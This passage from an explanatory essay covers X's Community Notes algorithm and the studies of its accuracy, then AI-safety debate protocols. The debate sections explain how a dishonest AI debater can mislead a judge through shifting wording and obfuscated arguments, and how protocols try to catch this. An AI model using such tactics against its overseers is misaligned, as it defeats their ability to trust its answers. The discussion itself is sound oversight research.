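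A writer marks the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", explains why and usually links to sources. Raters then choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. If X simply averaged these ratings, the larger or busier political camp could publish whatever it liked. X instead fits a model to the whole record of ratings. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out its formula for predicting how a particular rater will rate a particular note:

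predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The constant reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive if they are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The note term measures the note's remaining appeal after the formula accounts for generosity and shared viewpoint.

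People who rate the same notes the same way end up close together on the line. The main divide is between left and right, so X does not need to ask anyone about politics.

The software fits the model by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each constant, rater term and note term, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because large viewpoints are penalized less than large note terms, the model tends to explain one-sided enthusiasm by viewpoint rather than the note term.

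X displays a note when its note term reaches 0.40, a threshold that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) confirmed in November 2026. A note at −0.08 or below is marked "not helpful", and one in between stays at "needs more ratings", where only contributors see it. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes further checks in the live system, including a minimum number of helpful ratings and a rule that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X recalculates the status as ratings arrive and generally locks it after two weeks.

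### Two notes with the same average rating

Suppose 16 people rate each of two notes as either "helpful" or "not helpful". Twelve raters lean left, with a viewpoint of +1, and four lean right, with a viewpoint of −1. The constant is 0.2, and every rater term is zero.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 12 on the left | 12 | 9 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 4 on the right | 0 | 3 |
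| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

For Note A, the model has to predict 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right. If *t* is the note term and *v* is the note's viewpoint, then 0.2 + *t* + *v* = 1 and 0.2 + *t* − *v* = 0, which gives *t* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.5. For Note B, both camps average 0.75, so *v* = 0 and *t* = 0.55. The penalties barely change *t*, leaving it at 0.30 for Note A and lowering it to 0.54 for Note B.

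In this example, the note term is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus the constant. The midpoint does not depend on how many raters each camp has, so the twelve on the left cannot outvote the four on the right.

But the formula does not require each camp to approve. If everyone on the left and only one in five on the right found a note helpful, the midpoint would be 0.6 and the note term 0.40, which is just enough. The note's viewpoint would be 0.4, inside the permitted range. X would then depend on its other filters to stop the note. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) describes one that blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines.

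A single line also cannot represent every kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and allowed each viewpoint two dimensions. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. It was largely independent of left and right, and it helped the model predict ratings that were not used to fit it. When two conservatives who disagree about whether to believe a health agency both approve a note, they may be agreeing despite a real difference in viewpoint, but X's model treats them as having the same view.

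This second divide also predicts which notes X publishes. Among heavily rated notes that hardly split raters by politics, X published 71.5% of those that also hardly split raters by institutional trust, and 11.7% of those that split raters most by trust. Andreou and Sirivianos do not conclude that X should have published the notes it left out. Some may have been less helpful on their merits, and adding the second dimension did not raise their note terms.

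### The accuracy of the notes

A system like this can display incorrect notes, fail to display correct ones, withdraw them after display, or show them too late to matter. Evidence about one of these failures is of little use for judging the others, though people often cite it as if it applied to them too.

The best result for accuracy comes from a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist examined a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022. They judged 97% accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. About half the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones, such as blogs.

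*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a less favorable result for 634 health notes that raters had found helpful. It used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to check whether each note's sources were relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note represented them faithfully. The model judged that 89 notes (14.0%) misrepresented relevant sources and that roughly another 11% cited irrelevant ones. Two experts reviewed the 89 notes and found claims that the sources did not support, distorted details and overstated conclusions.

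These results are compatible because the *JAMA* reviewers judged whether notes were accurate, while Wu and colleagues tested whether the cited sources supported the notes' claims. A note can correctly reject a post's claim but cite a page that doesn't refute it. For example, one post in Wu and colleagues' sample claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note that cited a general page from the association about preventing heart disease, which did not mention COVID-19 vaccines.

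The two studies suggest that health notes are usually right but that raters often do not check the links. Wu and colleagues think raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That mistake would matter more on a subject where fluent falsehoods were common, but both studies covered only health. The 14% figure is also less reliable than a count by human specialists would be, because the AI judge makes mistakes.

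Raters may also wrongly reject notes. Of 634 notes they rejected, 44% passed both of Wu and colleagues' tests. Some of those notes may have been accurate but unnecessary, which is a legitimate reason to reject them.

### Which posts go without a note

X never displays most Community Notes. Chuai and colleagues found that it had displayed 43,782 of 437,396 notes (10.0%) by mid-2024. In the October 2026 data that Wack and Warren used, about 8.5% of all notes ever written had helpful status. Wu and colleagues found that 87.9% of health notes never left the "needs more ratings" status.

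That status covers two problems. Some notes have too few ratings, which more raters could fix. Others have plenty of ratings, but their support comes from one side, so more raters would help only if they included people from the other side who were willing to rate the note helpful.

A shortage of raters affects hard-to-check claims more than easy ones. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note. They asked 382 people in the United States how hard each claim would be to check. X displayed a note on 9.3% of the posts rated easiest to check and 5.0% of those rated hardest. In an analysis that followed posts over time, each step up in difficulty was associated with a roughly 23% lower rate of gaining a displayed note (hazard ratio 0.77).

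Contributors wrote as many notes for hard claims as for easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard claims. The best note on the hardest claims received nearly 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest. The people who did rate notes on hard claims were not significantly more hostile. Wack and colleagues attribute the gap to people avoiding the effort, although the notes on hard claims also cited somewhat fewer sources and may have been less convincing. An AI fact-checking system did not find the hard claims more likely to be true, so people were probably not holding back because they had correctly judged the claims to be true.

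The claims people found hard to check were also the ones they found most believable. Posts that were both hard to check and plausible got a displayed note 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.5% for posts that were easy to check. Survey participants disagreed widely about individual posts, but that kind of noise usually makes a relationship harder to detect rather than creating one.

### The Los Angeles vote count

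A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 shows the other way a note can fail. Posts claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes and that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate, had received none of them. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traces the claim to a delay in an automated feed from the Associated Press. The feed first added votes for a group of candidates that included Karen Bass and Nithya Raman, then added votes for the group that included Pratt sixty seconds later. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Across both updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521).

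Anyone could check the claim against the county's published results. The US Attorney in Los Angeles, who worked for a Republican administration, reviewed the official records and called it false. By 10 June contributors had written 60 notes on 29 posts with a combined 25 million views. Of these notes, 51 correctly refuted the claim and eight defended it, but X displayed none of the 60.

Nearly all the accurate notes had received enough ratings but lacked consensus, according to a tool that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones. By the previous section's account, the question should have been demonstrable, since the records were public and the arithmetic was simple. But a demonstration can persuade only people who accept the records, and many of the raters apparently did not, or did not want the note to appear. DiResta argues that bridging works well on scams, fake images and miracle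 cures, which no political camp wants to defend, but lets a motivated camp block a basic fact-check.

This rumour shows that a clear public record is not always enough to get a correction displayed, though a single case can't establish how often this happens. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that contributors checked a post without a note and found nothing wrong.

### Notes that disappear

A displayed note can later lose its helpful status and disappear. This happened to 13,202 (30.2%) of the 43,782 displayed notes in Chuai and colleagues' data. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by influential accounts.

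Ratings surged when a note became visible. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note writer's added support, while those with opposing records added negative ratings. Chuai and colleagues recalculated the outcomes under different assumptions about these later ratings and found that the opponents' reaction played a substantial part in notes being withdrawn. Newly discovered mistakes were probably not the main reason, since they should have turned supporters against the notes as well, but the larger audience may have found mistakes in some notes that early raters had missed.

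*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi et al., 2026) examines how much the display of notes depends on a few very active raters. About 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and the most active tenth are more partisan than the rest. Nudo and colleagues reran X's published code without the ratings of the ten most active people. Of 152,565 displayed notes, 4,587 (about 3%) no longer qualified for display. Deleting the ratings of the 10,000 most active people, who make up less than 1% of raters, changed many more results, especially among rejected notes.

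Deleting the same number of ratings at random would also have changed some outcomes, so these figures do not prove that the busiest raters distort the system. They do show that many notes are close enough to the threshold for a small organised group to change whether they are displayed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes users on Telegram organising to get displayed notes hidden again. In simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025), which Wack and colleagues summarise, coordinated raters who made up 5% to 20% of the total could completely suppress helpful notes on content they targeted.

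### What a displayed note does to the spread of a post

People share a post less after a note appears on it. Slaughter and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) compared posts that received a note with synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of similar posts chosen to match how the real post had been spreading. Over the 48 hours after X attached a note, reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44% relative to the controls, according to Wack and colleagues' summary.

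Notes attached within 12 hours of the post cut later reposts by about 50%, while notes attached after 47 hours had little effect. Notes are often attached too late to achieve the larger reduction. Wu and colleagues report that it typically took 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note on a misleading health post and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict.

The 46% also applies only to sharing after the note appears. Suppose a false post would collect 1,000 reposts, 800 of them before X attaches the note. Cutting the remaining 200 by 46% prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total. A drop in sharing also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people believe the post. The evidence that corrections change bystanders' beliefs comes mainly from the survey experiments in the previous section.

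### Why X cannot display a note that confirms a post

About a fifth of all notes are ones in which a contributor marks the post as "not misleading", and none of these can appear under the post. Wack and Warren traced this to X's published code, in which the two rules that promote a note to display skip "not misleading" notes. The rules that reject notes still apply to them.

X originally gave notes confirming that a post is true a status like any other note. It stopped scoring them in March 2022, after noticing that raters often marked them as unnecessary. It later resumed scoring them but does not let them reach "helpful" status, though it says it plans to allow that eventually. There is a reasonable case for the rule, because most posts do not need such a note and adding one to all of them would create clutter.

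The case for not displaying notes that confirm a post is accurate is weaker when people already doubt the post. Wack and Warren studied posts that users had asked Grok about, and Grok rated 51.4% of them true when it gave a clear verdict. Contributors had written 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in the sample. Raters marked those notes helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading, but X had no way to display the confirming notes.

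The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's accuracy, and its individual verdicts are only moderately reliable. They match fact-checkers' verdicts less than 60% of the time, though fact-checkers agree with each other only slightly more often. The overall share is more reliable because errors in each direction partly cancel out. When Wack and Warren used a second AI system's judgements as the standard, the share of true posts was 50.2%.

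Grok and the raters also disagree about some posts that do carry a note. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. Since the two groups were about the same size, roughly one in five displayed notes was on a post that Grok had rated true. More than a third of those notes added context or disputed a side issue, so only about one in eight displayed notes seems to conflict with Grok's rating of the main claim. Either the note or Grok could be wrong in each case.

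Grok typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But asking Grok is a form of open consultancy, since nobody opposes its answer, and Grok is weakest when a story is new. DiResta found that in the first hours of the Los Angeles rumour, Grok called the result anomalous but said the data might be incomplete. It rejected the rumour only after corrections had appeared online, and by then some contributors had cited Grok as proof that the rumour was true.

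### Notes written by AI

In mid-2025 X began letting developers connect AI programs that write notes, though people still do all the rating that decides which notes appear. Purnell, who writes for the R Street Institute, a policy group that favours limited regulation of platforms, analysed the notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. By March the AI accounts were writing about one note in eight.

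Purnell also compared just the notes that received a verdict of helpful or not helpful. Raters found 88.8% of those AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. These figures imply that about 20% of AI notes reached a verdict, compared with 13% of human notes. AI notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to reach a verdict and, once they had one, 1.3 times as likely to be rated helpful, so most of their advantage came from reaching a verdict more often.

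Better writing or easier targets could explain both numbers. A program that sticks to fake images and scams will avoid the posts where raters can't agree or don't vote. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one, and they praised the notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced. Wu and colleagues held the post constant by asking three annotators to choose between a human note and one by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, for each of 100 health posts. The annotators preferred the AI note in 87% of comparisons. This suggests that AI writes better notes, at least on health, but does not show how much of the 18.0% comes from the choice of posts.

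In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, which the AI model Grok drafts when an experienced contributor flags a post. Human contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version for them to rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written by 5 May, which covered 10,600 posts.

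After criticism, both the final and best versions of the notes scored higher on average than the first drafts, although many notes got worse before they improved. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among those associated with the largest gains, about 0.085 on the scale where 0.40 is enough for display. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller gains. These results come from 285 revisions, and contributors chose which drafts to criticise, so the challenges may not have caused all of the improvement.

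Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same months. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, while the median human note had 23. Most people who rated a first draft did not come back for the second, so each revision needed many new raters. De and colleagues also found that 76.5% of the posts with Collaborative Notes had no other kind of note, so the low rate may partly reflect posts that nobody else wanted to write notes for.

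AI can now write as many corrections as a platform could want, but the number of people willing to rate them has not kept up. Even a good note does not reach readers if nobody rates it.

### Whether agreement across camps is a sign of truth

Supporters of bridging think that agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note is right. A partisan may approve a false note because it embarrasses the other side, but the other side has no such reason to approve it. Experiments on crowds lend some support to this view. Allen and colleagues (2021), as described by Wack and colleagues, found that politically balanced groups of as few as twelve laypeople could judge news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. But those participants had to rate what the researchers gave them, while contributors on X can skip whatever looks difficult or unpleasant.

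Critics reply that the system measures whether a correction is acceptable. When a claim is disputed, DiResta suggests, the system may test "whether people who disagree about it can agree on a note" instead of whether the claim is true. Platforms do not entirely dispute this. Meta's *Community Notes* page, which describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, presents it as a way to show information people find helpful, because the company does not want to be an arbiter of truth.

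An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose contributors propose 100 notes that favour the left, 80 of them accurate. Raters on the left approve 90% of the notes, accurate or not. Raters on the right approve 40% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones. If the two groups judge independently and X displays only the notes that both approve, it will display about 29 accurate notes and one inaccurate note. About 97% of the displayed notes are accurate, but so are about 51 of the 70 notes that X withholds, or 73%.

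Approval by both camps is therefore strong evidence that a note is accurate, but a lack of such approval is only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. All the useful information in the example comes from the camp that did not want to agree. If that camp stopped approving any accurate notes, as seems to have happened in Los Angeles, no accurate note would appear, however good its evidence.

The example also assumes that the camps make different mistakes. Bridging can filter out errors that come from politics, but not errors that both camps share, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The health notes with irrelevant links may be such a case, since a neat explanation and an official-looking source can appeal to readers of any party who do not open the link.

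A similar system could help readers interpret the absence of a correction by telling them whether a proposed one had received too few ratings, divided the opposing camps or been judged unhelpful. X gives the same "needs more ratings" status to notes that few people have rated and notes that raters disagree about, and ordinary readers do not see even that status. They may take the lack of a note as a sign that a post is accurate. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

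## What the judge must check for honest debaters to win

A reader who trusts a post because no correction appears under it is inferring something from silence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts worked out when that is reasonable. They found that rivals competing to sway a decision will bring out every relevant fact between them only under certain conditions, and AI debate has to meet similar ones.

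### Rivals who can hide evidence but cannot forge it

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, each party holds verifiable information, which it can show or withhold but cannot falsify. Suppose a man selling a car has an inspection report with a score from 1 to 5. If the score is 5, he shows the report. A buyer who sees no report can conclude that the score is 4 or lower, which gives a seller with a 4 a reason to show his, and so on down the scale. In the end only a seller with a 1 withholds his report, so a buyer who sees no report can conclude that the score is 1.

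This buyer learns the truth without a rival seller, but she has to know that a report exists and that the seller would show a good one. A trusting buyer who hears nothing assumes the car is average, so she overpays for a bad one. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough when she isn't both.

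Competition does help the trusting buyer if someone else has a copy of the bad report and wants her to see it. More generally, the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica say that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Rivalry alone doesn't ensure this. Two companies selling similar drugs may compete fiercely, but if both drugs cause the same side effect, neither company gains by mentioning it.

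AI debate creates the necessary opposition by scoring one side's loss as the other's gain. But the scoring doesn't stop debaters from making things up, and a judge who can't tell true statements from false ones has no verifiable information to work with. So the rules have to lead the debate from claims the judge can't check to one the judge can.

### Splitting the disputed half

Irving and colleagues do this by having the debaters narrow their disagreement. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the total of eight receipts. The amounts are 14, 9, 22, 5, 17, 31, 8 and 12, which add up to 118, but Alice says 128. The judge has time to open only one receipt. Each round, Alice splits the disputed receipts into two halves and gives a total for each, and Bob says which total is wrong.

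| Round | Alice's disputed total | How Alice splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipts 1–8: 128 | 1–4: 50, 5–8: 78 | 5–8 |
| 2 | Receipts 5–8: 78 | 5–6: 48, 7–8: 30 | 7–8 |
| 3 | Receipts 7–8: 30 | 7: 18, 8: 12 | 7 |

The judge opens receipt 7, finds 8 instead of the 18 Alice claimed, and rules for Bob. Alice could have added the extra 10 to a different receipt, but she had to add it to at least one, because the judge checks that each pair of halves adds up to the total above it. If she had given the true total, both halves would have been right in every round, so Bob would have had to dispute a correct figure and would have lost when the judge opened the receipt.

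A million receipts would take 20 rounds, because each round halves the number in dispute. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a large limit. There are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, too many to test one by one. But 100 rounds of halving reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, gives a measure of how far this extends a judge's reach. A judge working alone can answer questions that take a reasonable amount of time to solve. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. An opponent adds more. If *H* is the judge's decision on question *q*, Alice wins a two-statement debate when

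∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some statement *x* that the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y*. Longer debates add more of these alternating terms. When the number of turns can grow in step with the size of the question, debate reaches a class called PSPACE. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would have to run for longer than the age of the universe. Perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves is one example.

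Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. They offered this as an analogy, because the proof assumes a judge who follows a fixed procedure without mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the receipts game, unlimited computing power means that Bob can always work out which half is wrong. He can do this by adding up the receipts himself, but for many arguments he would have no such method.

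### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A team at OpenAI tried out debate with people in 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Dishonest debaters often evaded challenges by using vague wording. For example, "the iceberg's displacement" could mean that of the ice alone or of the ice with its air, and debaters could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument their opponent attacked.

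The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy comes from before it was clear which point would be decisive, so it can't tailor its answer. If its answer conflicts with what the opponent says now, the judge sees both. AI models are easy to copy, but human debaters had to approximate this, for example by going back and replaying the debate after an unexpected answer.

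In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that cross-examination did not help with. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which neither debater in the example can find. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which.

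The halving game then fails. If there is one flaw and Bob has to guess which half contains it, he has a 50% chance of choosing correctly each round, so his chance of reaching it after 20 rounds is about one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about physics, where they believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, repeating the process many times. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false but reasonable-sounding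 assumptions to support the wrong answer.

A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument about one of the physics questions. It already had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete, and the largest disagreement the judge might have to settle about any step was whether it was nearly certain or 96% likely. Small differences like this matter when every step has to hold. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely, the whole argument is 74% likely. At 96% each, it is 29% likely. Few judges could tell 99% from 96% by reading a paragraph about an unfamiliar subject.

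Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough that an opponent would have found any flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. Later protocols have relied on one of these conditions.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols in which the opponent can search the whole argument. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all her reasoning in steps that a person could check, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

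*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this to a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI system lists the studies it found and predicts whether an expert would see a clear flaw in the methods of each. Its opponent disputes one prediction, so the expert reads only that study instead of hundreds.

Obfuscation fails here because Bob can check each step separately. A proof that RSA-2048 has no factors would need a line for every candidate factor, which is too many to write. But honest debaters also have to write out every step. An AI model may have learned a shortcut that gives the answer in a few steps, while a version people could check might be about as long as all of the model's training text. If Alice writes only the short version and expands whichever step Bob challenges, she can obfuscate again, because Bob may not know which step to challenge.

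In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (February 2026) calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. They treated a computation as a network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits (ones or zeros) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output is wrong. If there are *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then checks that gate by reading three more bits, its two inputs and its output. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, and doubling the number of gates adds only one.

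For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, there is provably a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million bits, the estimate is about 20. The judge can't do much better, because if every bit of an *n*-bit input matters to the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read, and make occasional mistakes, saves at most three bits.

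Nearly all of the bits in the gate example specify where the judge should look, so the count is a poor guide to how long a person would need to assess a difficult step. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice's transcript may be as long as the whole computation, and Bob has to find the bad gate. Even if the judge needs almost no time to read, an obfuscated argument still succeeds if Bob can't find the flaw.

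### Asking the opponent for probabilities

The year before Brown-Cohen and Irving counted the judge's bits, they and their colleagues proposed a protocol that lets an opponent win without finding the flaw (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. The debate moves on to that claim, and in the last round a person judges the claim that remains.

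Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. In the final round, Alice says whether Bob's estimate for a claim is too low or too high. She wins the gap between his estimate and the truth if she is right, and loses it if she is wrong. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even if she says it is too high. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from Bob's failure to find the false claim, because she can't find it either.

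The protocol rejects false arguments even when they are obfuscated. To win with a true argument, Alice needs to know the right answer to every smaller claim, and her argument has to be stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the chance that the conclusion fails is at most ρ times the chance that the least certain smaller claim is wrong. When 50 claims all have to be true, ρ is 50, so Bob could give each claim a 98% chance of being true and still consistently deny the conclusion. Alice can therefore lose with a sound argument.

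Bob's work also takes a lot of computation if Alice makes many claims at once. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round, so ten claims give a factor of about a billion. The definition of stability used here comes from the July 2026 revision, which also corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition.

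In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but left open how often real questions have such evidence. Barnes replied that the protocol did not solve the examples that had started the discussion. She wrote that rejecting anything that might be obfuscated had always been possible, and that the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look the same. Irving agreed that obfuscation still needed testing in practice. He also warned that the two debaters must have similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

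### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice breaks her claim into parts and answers each one. Bob can then object that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, using weights he has calculated, and the debate continues there.

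One of their examples is a claim that most papers on a subject support some statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of choosing a paper she has misreported. If she instead says that 50 support it, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

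Li and colleagues measure this fragility by giving each part of the argument a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, equivalent to the stability parameter ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If the rules set the limit at 4, Alice may make the 66-paper argument but not the 50-paper one.

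Bob's chance of catching a false claim shrinks with each level of the argument, but is still at least 1/ρᵈ after *d* levels. With a limit of ρ = 4 and three levels, his chance is at least 1/64 per attempt, so about 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance overall. Each repetition needs at most one human judgment. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million.

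Honesty is the best strategy here whatever the other debater does, and this is guaranteed for each question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob can win on average, with a strategy that may depend on Alice's. This difference could matter in training, because a strategy that works against every opponent should be easier to learn than one that has to change with the opponent.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better for arguments of this form if it can access human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Any such method needs roughly ρᵈ answers, so a fragile argument still takes many answers to verify even when Bob is honest and helpful. They discuss a July 2026 method by Chen, Kalai and Xi that removes the opponent but requires Alice to fix the whole computation at the start. Someone preparing a question for debate can therefore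 gain a good deal by asking for several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

### Fact checks that made judges worse

These protocols all control which claim the judge checks, but an experiment published in April 2026 let the judge choose. It used three descriptions of fictional continents, each about a page long, and 106 questions about the continents' politics and history. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from 2024, could read the descriptions, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could ask a fact-checker, also a copy of the larger model, whether the description supported a particular statement. The fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

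The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each percentage comes from 318 judgments, except the one for 20 checks, which comes from 39.

| Fact checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge got six of its 318 verdicts wrong with no checks and 30 wrong with two. The perfect score with 20 checks is encouraging, but it comes from only 39 attempts, and a judge who was wrong 7% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it. The smaller judge's increase from no checks to one could also be due to chance.

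Judges got some debates right without fact-checks but wrong with them, for two main reasons. In about 60% of these cases for the larger judge, the fact-checker wrongly rejected a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but mentioned no dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed". The fact-checker answered "no", and the honest debater lost credibility.

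In about 80% of its cases, the smaller judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the dishonest debater's conclusion. A check helps a judge decide between two answers only if its result is likely to depend on which answer is right. Both debaters could have cited the same irrelevant fact, so confirming it gave the judge no evidence for either answer.

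In the receipts game, the equivalent mistake would be to open receipt 1, find the 14 that Alice reported, and conclude that her total of 128 is right. The rules prevent this by sending the judge to receipt 7, which Bob disputes and which decides the outcome. The fact-checker's wrong answers are like misprinted receipts. The theorems assume that whoever settles the final step is always, or at least reliably, right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out what would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe, lists good human input as an assumption alongside the absence of obfuscated arguments.

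The experiment doesn't contradict the theorems, because it didn't meet their conditions. Its debaters made three statements each, never had to narrow their disagreement to a single claim, and hadn't been trained to play the game well. It also reported no direct-answer baseline, so we can't tell from the 1.9% how much the arguments helped.

The experiment's results are still a warning for anyone who plans to give a judge a search engine and a few minutes. An organiser could instead have each debater name the opposing claim they most want checked, and ask the other side beforehand whether its answer depends on that claim. The fact-checker should also have to quote the passage each "no" is based on, which would have exposed the mistake about the iron. The experiment didn't test either change.

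## Putting a debate before human judges

Anyone running a debate for human judges has to decide what evidence the judges may see, whether to verify the debaters' quotations, how long the debaters may argue, and who assigns the sides. Much of what researchers know about these choices comes from one task, in which judges assess an argument about a story they haven't read.

### Questions about an unread story

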